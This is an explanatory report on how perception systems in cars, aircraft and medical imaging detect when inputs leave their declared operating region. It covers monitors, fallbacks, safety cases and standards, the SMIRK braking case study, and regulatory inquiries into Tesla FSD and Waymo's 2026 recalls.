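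The check of image properties worked less well with other kinds of damage. Under a medium "frosted" blur, it cut the 38.6% error rate by only 6.0 percentage points. In the heaviest fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71%. Fog is outside this system's operational design domain, so the designers would want it to reject those images. A system meant for use in fog would need a different monitor.

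Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for deployment in safety-critical systems. They regard lost availability as a major open problem for every type of monitor they tested, though they accept high rejection rates for damaged images because such damage is rare. Their calculations don't include the disruption caused by the fallback, which could range from a pilot glancing at an instrument to an abandoned landing.

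### Images that a clinic's system will not grade

A clinic rarely has to act within seconds. Staff can retake a poor image or send it to a human reader, but both take staff time, and the patient may leave before anyone has a result.

Thailand has tested this on a large scale in screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if it isn't treated early. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's 2020 report *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a system that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

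Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system rejected images below a set quality, which was a sensible precaution because the model had learned from high-quality scans. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

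Under the study's original rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them past the quality check. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported that the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

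The researchers changed the fallback during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patients' medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This did not require changing the model or its quality threshold, but it moved the burden from patients to specialists, who were already scarce. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, specialists checked every image as a safety measure, which is safer still but does not reduce their reading.

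Other programmes try to get a better image first. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes an American primary-care service that screened 1,052 patients. If the software couldn't grade an image, staff used eye drops to widen the patient's pupil, took another photograph and ran the software again. Widening the pupil removes the cause of some rejections while the patient is still in the clinic, but it can't help much if a cataract is blocking the view.

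Rejection rates depend heavily on how clinics take their images. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images were good enough to grade in a Spanish programme that used one type of camera and identical lighting throughout. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%.

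A low rejection rate can also be a bad sign. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared software with human graders on 686 eyes at a health centre in India. The graders judged the images of 50 eyes too poor to assess, and 21 of those eyes had cataracts. The software rejected only 4 of the 50, which caused almost no inconvenience but meant that it gave results for 46 eyes the graders had considered impossible to grade from those images.

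A referral protects patients only if they attend. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients attended when they got an immediate result with AI support, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. These figures cover referrals in general, not only those for rejected images. If one in five patients had an ungradable image and 51.5% of them attended, about 97 of every 1,000 people screened would get no assessment. In the simple version of the three measures, each of these rejections would count only as a safety gain or a loss of availability, even if the patient went home with an undiagnosed but treatable disease.

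Studies of such systems often leave out patients with ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies excluded these images from their results. Those studies' accuracy figures therefore apply only to patients whose images the software accepted.

### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

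A system can decide the cases where it has high confidence and defer the rest to a clinician, instead of rejecting only poor images. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on chest X-rays with possible signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The table shows the accuracy of four ways of dividing the work.

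| Who reads the X-ray | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 0.808 | 0.767–0.850 |
| Physician first, with uncertain cases going to the model | 0.824 | 0.781–0.862 |
| Model alone | 0.847 | 0.806–0.887 |
| Model first, with uncertain cases going to a physician | 0.869 | 0.835–0.903 |

With the best strategy, the model could decide up to 79% of the cases. That strategy outperforms the model alone by only about two percentage points, and the intervals overlap a good deal. The evidence that deferral saves physicians' time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves diagnosis.

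The benefit also depends on whether the model's confidence still indicates how accurate it is when the images change. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested deferral on images of the digestive tract. When the test images came from a random split of the data, the model correctly classified every image in the quarter it was most confident about. When their resolution differed from that of the training images, its accuracy was 85.2% on the quarter it was most confident about, compared with 68.3% on all images.

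That increase came mainly from recognising normal images. Even in the quarter of images where it was most confident, the model found only 61.1% of the abnormalities. The system had to defer the other three-quarters to reach this level, and those contained most of the remaining abnormalities. A clinic could use the model to set aside some apparently normal images, but it would miss disease in some of them and would need experts to read nearly everything else.

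Deferral also requires enough clinicians to read the deferred scans. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* recommends that clinics account for human review capacity when they set a threshold. That capacity has to cover days when more scans are deferred than average. If a clinic takes 200 scans a day and normally defers 5%, a specialist has 10 to read. If a new scanner makes the images look unfamiliar and the deferral rate rises to 40%, the specialist has 80. The clinic then has to delay results or relax the threshold at a time when the model may have become less reliable.

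The clinician's judgement may not be independent of the model either. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined breast-imaging cases in which the AI's risk estimate was wrong. The trainees changed their care recommendation to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct diagnostic category. More experienced readers may be harder to sway, but if a monitor has rejected a prediction, it would be safer for the clinician to read the image before seeing that prediction.

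## How does a safety argument use the declared region?

To show that a car or a medical device is safe, its makers have to connect the evidence on the model, the monitor and the fallback in a safety case. Good test results for the monitor and a carefully planned fallback are not enough on their own. Hodge and colleagues point out that the claims in a safety case hold only inside the ODD. The argument therefore has to cover leaving the ODD as well as working inside it.

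A safety case that relies on a declared region needs all four of these claims to be true:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors inside the region are rare enough | Tests on new, labelled inputs from inside the region | A different mix of cases after release |
| The monitor detects exits in time | Recorded or staged exits, timed from the start of the problem to the alarm | Kinds of exit that nobody staged |
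| The fallback is safe | Simulations and trials that start at the moment of an alarm | Situations that leave no safe action, such as dense traffic |
| Exits are rare enough for the system to be useful | Counts of rejections during trial operation | A new season, road or scanner |

Good evidence for one claim can't make up for a gap in another. Google's eye-screening system, for instance, was accurate in the laboratory but rejected too many images to work smoothly in Thai clinics. False alarms make a system less useful just as real exits from the declared region do, because the system falls back in both cases.

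How rare an error must be depends on its consequences. Ferreira and colleagues note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change a car's behaviour, while missing a pedestrian can kill someone. With a simple sensor, engineers can turn a safety goal into a rule. For example, a factory robot that must not hit anyone can compare its braking distance with the distance its laser measures. But a car that braked for everything its laser detected would be unusable, and engineers can't tell from raw pixel values whether a collision is coming. They therefore have to write requirements for the network's output, such as a limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres, and then show that the whole car is safe if the network meets them. Ferreira and colleagues call the link between perception errors and the safety of the whole system an unsolved problem.

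### Why missed exits can outweigh ordinary errors

A simple sum shows how the claims combine. Let $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ be the shares of inputs from inside and outside the region, and $e_{in}$ the model's error rate inside it. Let $m$ be the share of outside inputs that the monitor misses, and $e_{out}$ the model's error rate on those missed inputs. The share of inputs on which the system trusts a wrong prediction is then about

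$$R = p_{in}\, e_{in} + p_{out}\, m\, e_{out}$$

Suppose 2% of inputs fall outside the declared region and the model is wrong on 0.1% of those inside. The monitor misses 30% of the outside inputs, and the model is wrong on 40% of the ones it misses. The error rate per input is then $0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.00098$ from inside the region and $0.02 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.0024$ from missed exits. In 100,000 inputs, that means 98 errors inside the region and 240 after missed exits. Missed exits cause 71% of the errors, although 98% of inputs are inside the region. Halving the monitor's miss rate would prevent 120 errors, compared with 49 from halving the error rate inside the region.

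$e_{in}$ is the only error rate here that an ordinary test set measures. The share of outside inputs is hard to measure because developers mostly depend on the monitor to find them. If the monitor in the example also rejects 5% of inside inputs, it rejects 1,400 inputs from outside and 4,900 from inside. Its rejection rate of 6.3% is more than three times the true share of outside inputs. People could review the rejected inputs and pick out the 1,400, but they would still have to find the other 600 among 93,700 accepted inputs. A random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would contain about six of them. The share also varies with place and season, so a summer trial in one city is weak evidence of the share in another city in winter.

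Developers can measure $m$ only on exits they have recorded or staged, and the result depends heavily on which exits they choose. For example, the monitor that caught all of Keser and colleagues' dense-fog scenes missed many of the light-fog scenes, so it has no single miss rate for fog.

The error rate $e_{out}$ is even harder to estimate, because it applies only to the outside inputs that the monitor fails to detect. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 outside inputs and the monitor misses 30 of the 100. If the monitor's misses are independent of the model's errors, about 6 errors go undetected, and $e_{out}$ is 20%. If the same features cause both to fail, all 20 errors could go undetected, and $e_{out}$ would be 67%. The rate could also be below 20%, since the monitor may miss only mildly unusual images that the model still reads correctly. Developers therefore can't use the model's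 error rate on all outside inputs as $e_{out}$ in the sum.

These uncertainties multiply. If $p_{out}$ is plausibly between 1% and 4%, $m$ between 20% and 50%, and $e_{out}$ between 20% and 60%, the missed-exit term could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.012, a thirtyfold range.

Even $e_{in}$ can change after release while every input stays inside the region. Suppose the region covers daylight and dusk, and the model is wrong on 0.05% of daylight images and 1% of dusk images. If 5% of the test images show dusk, $e_{in}$ is about 0.1%, as in the example. If winter raises the share of dusk images to 30%, $e_{in}$ rises to 0.34%. Errors inside the region now outnumber those after missed exits, but a monitor working correctly would raise no alarm, because dusk is inside the region. A safety case should therefore state the mix of cases behind its error rate as well as the region's limits.

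Like the simple measures for the runway detector, the sum also treats every rejection as harmless.

### What the standards require

Established software standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars, predate learned perception, and Delseny and colleagues explain why they suit it poorly. An assessor can review the written instructions that determine what conventional software does, but a learned component's behaviour comes mainly from its data. Training also involves chance, whereas conventional software is essentially deterministic.

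ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means dangers that arise in cars even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera system that works as built but doesn't recognise a pedestrian in reflective clothing. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, based on a late draft of the standard. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and change the design where the risk is too high. They then test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list, and repeat the cycle until they judge the remaining risk small enough. Missed exits belong largely to the unknown scenarios, so the standard directs effort at the term in the sum that is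 hardest to measure.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage datasets as carefully as other safety-related work, and support an assurance argument with evidence. It also covers measures during operation, after release.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that addresses a list of topics, including what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD. It also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For a declared region, an indicator might be the number of exits per thousand kilometres. If the safety case assumes ten and the fleet records fifty, the argument needs revision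 even if nobody has been hurt.

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the component's safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, and the process produces 34 pieces of evidence in all. The top-level claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within the ODD.

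The second version of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, is the most explicit of these documents about monitoring. EASA expects a system to check whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. Checking the six landing ranges in the runway example would cover only range, and a feature-space monitor could help with distribution.

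None of these documents sets a maximum value for $R$. Borg and colleagues observe that developers have to decide how to collect the evidence for ISO 21448 and how to argue that it is sufficient. This flexibility is reasonable, because an acceptable error rate for a warning light would be far too high for automatic steering. But it also lets two companies follow the same standard and accept very different risks.

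### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and published the entire safety case, the code and the data. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They chose a very narrow ODD, in which the car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

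The system works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A small version of the object detector YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. Simple rules exclude absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

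The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers (here 1,024) and then rebuilds the image from them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004. After one rejection, the system ignores the object for the rest of the encounter.

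SMIRK's fallback is to leave the driver in control without braking. Borg and colleagues chose it after a hazard workshop. They judged that a driver can often brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can do nothing when the car suddenly brakes for no reason, which can also be fatal. The monitor therefore runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. It can prevent needless braking but can't recover a missed pedestrian, and whenever it wrongly rejects a detection, it adds a miss. SMIRK also has no display, so the driver doesn't learn that a detection was rejected. The fallback is safe only if the driver is already watching the road, and the evidence for this is a judgement made at the workshop rather than a test with drivers.

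A separate team tested the detector and the monitor on 208,884 new images. These showed cubes, pyramids and three people who did not appear in training: a businesswoman, a child and a road worker. The table compares the results with the project's limits.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
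| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor. Within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 330 to 23, and it rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. But it also raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. It rejected about nine correct detections for every false one it removed. That ratio depends on the test images, 97% of which show pedestrians, but it shows how much the safety case relies on an attentive driver.

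Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added over all distances, 2,546 were images of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. All three were new to the system, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference. The detector itself missed the road worker in only 54 images. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is well within the requirement, but it doesn't show that the monitor makes SMIRK protect one kind of pedestrian less well.

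The written requirement for five-frame sequences is that 99% contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The results use a limit of 3% instead. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the original 1%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements and don't explain the change.

The complete system then went through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. It braked for every pedestrian at the first opportunity and never for a shape. The car still hit two pedestrians. One started only 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which had hardly slowed from 16 metres per second on impact. Both cases counted as passes because the test only required the system to start braking. The team repeated all the encounters with random changes of up to 10%, and the system passed again. However, even if the 50 pedestrian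 encounters were a random sample of real ones, braking in all of them would not rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%. Only four of the original 25 involved the road worker.

In terms of the risk sum, SMIRK offers good evidence on $e_{in}$, since its simulator can produce thousands of labelled images from within the ODD. The evidence on $m$ is much weaker. The monitor missed none of the simple shapes, but these are an easy test compared with the animals, signs and plastic bags on a real road. The team's first monitor examined the whole image and detected nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not detect the shapes because their effect was lost in the background. The final monitor examines only the area around the detected object, and its tests took place in the same clear daylight as the training, so they don't show whether it would detect that the car had left the ODD because night had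 fallen.

There is no evidence on $p_{out}$, and a simulator could hardly provide any because, as Borg and colleagues note, its scenes contain only what someone has put there. They conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence for SMIRK within its ODD. That seems fair if the system includes a constantly attentive driver, but the evidence would be a weak basis for a car that drives itself.

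### Who checks the monitor?

SMIRK's monitor changed which pedestrians the car would brake for, so it needed as much scrutiny as the detector. Engineers traditionally keep safety monitors simple so they can be confident the monitors work. Checking a temperature limit takes one comparison, but SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, another neural network with its own training data and failures.

Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. At ten frames a second, a monitor that is right 99% of the time is wrong once every ten seconds on average. They recommend redundancy for monitors as well as for models. They also criticise studies that equate being outside the region with being unsafe. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, though a general monitor may flag the colour. The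 safety case still can't show that the robot is safe there, because its evidence came from buildings with white ceilings.

They recommend that developers set measurable requirements for the monitor at the start of a project, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust detector". SMIRK only partly follows this advice, because it sets a limit on false detections for the detector and monitor together but none on the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor may miss.

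The monitor also has to be fast enough. Hodge and colleagues found that very few studies report how long a monitor takes, and even fewer consider the longest time it could take. In testing, SMIRK's perception component typically took 22 milliseconds and at most 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds between frames. But testing doesn't guarantee a maximum, and another computer might be slower.

Learned monitors are often criticized for sharing the blind spots of the models they monitor, and some clearly do. For example, a monitor that uses the model's own feature vectors can't detect a dog whose features match those of a cat. Hodge and colleagues note that when a detector is part of the model, its performance is closely tied to the model's.

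A monitor that is a separate network can make different mistakes from the network it checks. SMIRK's detector and the autoencoder that monitors it learned from largely the same images. The autoencoder rejected all the cubes and pyramids that had fooled the detector, but it also rejected many images of the road worker whom the detector recognised easily. Ferreira and colleagues anticipate this, pointing out that two networks can learn different features from the same data, so an autoencoder may add a bias of its own.

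Training a detector and its monitor on the same data can still leave gaps in both. SMIRK's monitor, an autoencoder, could not reliably tell a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone so near. Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. At 9 kilometres per hour or more, an object four seconds ahead is at least 10 metres away, so the lack of monitoring matters mainly when someone steps out just in front of the car.

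A large pretrained network may fill some of these gaps, but its training data may already include the images that developers use as outside examples. If so, test results may not carry over to images that are new to the network.

A monitor that uses different physical evidence from the model is less likely to fail at the same time as the model. For example, a laser scanner can check whether the camera network's outline of an object matches the object's actual shape and position. Ferreira and colleagues describe an aircraft-taxiing experiment that combined several sensors, conventional vision software and image reconstruction. The monitors stopped the network every time it would have steered the aircraft off the runway. But such checks work mainly for geometry, so a laser can confirm that something is in the road but not that a mark on a mammogram is a tumour.

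Developers have to measure how often the monitor misses inputs that the model gets wrong, rather than assume that the two fail independently or together. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and the monitor misses 10% of all problems. If the two failed independently, 0.1% of inputs would produce undetected errors, but if the monitor misses 60% of the inputs that the model gets wrong, the rate is 0.6%. This test covers only errors that the developers know about, so the system still needs a safe fallback and checks after release.

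Having separate teams build the model and the monitor can also help, as Ferreira and colleagues suggest, because safety engineers may question assumptions that the model's developers share. Training the model and monitor jointly can make them work better together, but any change to the monitor then means retraining the model. If a monitor continues to learn after release, its behaviour drifts from what the safety case describes, so the developers have to update the safety case too.

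### Legal duties for vehicles and medical devices

UN Regulation No. 157 turns part of this argument into law in the countries that apply it. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour and the driver must take over on request. The manufacturer must declare the conditions under which the system works, and the car must recognise when they no longer hold and ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. When the car can foresee that the conditions will end, such as at the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough that it can still stop before that point.

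In January 2026, a UN working party approved broader draft rules for automated driving, which rely more on the safety case. The rules also include an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on how vehicles perform in service. These reports could provide figures on exits from the declared region that tests before release can't.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. For a mammography model, those circumstances might include implants or an untested make of scanner. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply to them. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a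 delay to August 2028 at the latest. In the meantime, makers must follow the EU's medical device rules, which also require instructions for use and surveillance after sale. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for its intended use, meaning the purpose the manufacturer offers it for. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe their test data, report performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor performance after release. Such guidance is not binding. The law does require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy at one hospital may never lead to such a report.

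A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve future changes to a model in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, its benefits and risks, and the tests it has to pass. For example, a plan could cover retraining a mammography model for a new type of scanner. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. This lets the manufacturer enlarge the safe region in controlled steps, but the device has to stay within its intended use.

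Intended use and an ODD both limit what a manufacturer promises. An ODD describes conditions around a vehicle, such as speed, weather and type of road, and the vehicle can check many of them itself. Intended use also covers what people do with the result. For example, two programs could use the same model to analyse the same mammograms, one to decide which scans a radiologist reads first and the other to decide which scans no radiologist reads. A missed cancer would delay a diagnosis in the first case and might prevent it in the second. No monitor in feature space could detect that a clinic was using the first program for the second purpose.

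Driving and medical imaging also differ in who is responsible for staying inside the region. An automated car has to detect that it has left the region while it is moving, whereas clinic staff usually decide whether a patient and a scan fit the device's intended use before the software runs. American doctors may also use a legally marketed device outside its approved use if they judge it will help a patient. A safety case for a medical device therefore depends on whether staff know the limits and have time to check them. If a model has never been tested on women with implants, the manufacturer can state this in the instructions, but a check in the software would protect patients more reliably when staff are busy.

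## How well do vehicles on the road notice that they are outside their region?

Manufacturers seldom publish how often their vehicles detect that they have left the safe region. Most of the public evidence comes from failures serious enough to lead to an investigation or a recall. Two American cases are documented well enough to examine. Tesla's driver-assistance system has a monitor for poor visibility, but federal investigators doubt that it works properly. Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the company's recall filings partly explain why.

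### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. This history comes from *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

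On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in reduced visibility was in a fatal crash. The car struck a pedestrian, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though NHTSA doesn't say so.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and now includes the 2025 and 2026 models. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

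The conditions are common ones, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found further crashes with the same two problems, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A missed exit means the monitor never detects the glare, whereas a late warning means it detects the exit but leaves the driver no time to brake.

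FSD and its monitor plausibly tend to fail together, since both depend on the same cameras, but this can't be established from the crashes. If FSD loses sight of a car and the monitor warns the driver in time, there is usually no crash to investigate, so crash files will mostly contain cases where both failed.

Radar could have provided a more independent check, because sunlight doesn't blind it and it works much better than a camera in fog. But radar doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid a collision. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests, the two cars that combined radar with a camera hit the dummy in most runs, while the Subaru Forester, which uses only cameras, hit it just once.

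### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the updated monitor might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In its summary of the upgraded inquiry, NHTSA expresses concern about both the original and the updated monitor.

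Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had updated the monitor or which vehicles had the new version. Even if photon counting works as described, better processing can't fully restore what fog and dust hide, because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

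Some of Tesla's public statements imply that few conditions, if any, fall outside FSD's region of operation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, quotes several of them. Chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement matches what the system can do.

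The driver is the fallback, and a driver who believes these statements has less reason to prepare to take over in fog. Tesla's website says in a footnote that FSD requires active supervision, but NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for preventing a collision.

In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert would annoy drivers less if most alerts were false alarms, but it could also make them more likely to miss a correct one. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

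The letter also asks for most of the figures that an outsider would need to judge the monitor:

- how often it correctly detected poor visibility, missed it, raised a false alarm and correctly stayed silent
- the threshold at which it triggers, and whether Tesla has moved it
- how many of its training and test examples show fog, glare or dust
- how long it takes to recognise poor visibility, and how long after that it alerts the driver
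- which visibility conditions it can't recognise at all

NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. When developers raise an alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, the system usually fails more often to notice that it has left its region. If Tesla did this, its records might show how much it reduced safety to make the ride smoother.

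Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Without the document's contents, the title is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers from 12 August to 23 September. The eight include the crash records and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The inquiry appears to be still open in December 2026, with no reported recall or closure. Electrek notes that NHTSA usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be September 2027, and then either closes the case or seeks a recall. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, so the public may never see the monitor's error counts.

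### What went wrong in Waymo's cars

A driverless car can fail outside its region in three ways. Its sensors may not pick up the hazard, its software may not recognise what the sensors picked up, or the car may recognise the hazard and respond badly. A better monitor could help with the first two, but the third needs a better fallback. The table applies this distinction to the events behind Waymo's 2026 recalls.

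| Event | What the cars did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, San Antonio, April | Detected the water, slowed down and drove in | Response; the reason is not stated |
| Closed freeway ramps, Phoenix, April | Drove past closure signs | Recognition |
| Closed freeway lanes, San Francisco Bay Area, May | Drove between cones into active construction | Recognition, response or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | Entered closed lanes | Not stated |
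| Police directing traffic by hand | Stopped, then sometimes moved off too early | Not stated, but the first response was correct |

The clearest case is a flood described in Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an unoccupied car met floodwater on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected that the water might be impassable but continued at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

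So the car detected the hazard, but its fallback was too weak. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the car kept going, and it left the space for the cause of the defect blank. The car may have underestimated the depth, or its rules may have only required it to slow down on a faster road, where a sudden stop is itself dangerous.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD as a first remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed in May. A restriction like this works even if the car can't judge water, but the company has to predict where a flood may occur, and the restriction also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

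### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls are more complicated because the problem came back after a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first group of events. On 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could mean that the perception software never detected them or misread them.

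On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car detected the cones but gave priority to another hazard, even a perfect monitor of its perception would have reported no fault, and the car would still have driven through.

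Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. This is a sensible fallback for uncertain perception, because the car no longer needs a confident detection before it drives more cautiously. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

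Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the later recall documents. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the update helped, because we would also need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

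Three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The police cars were presumably visible to its sensors. The public accounts don't show whether the software failed to recognise what the officers were doing or recognised it and responded wrongly.

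California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. The ban was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

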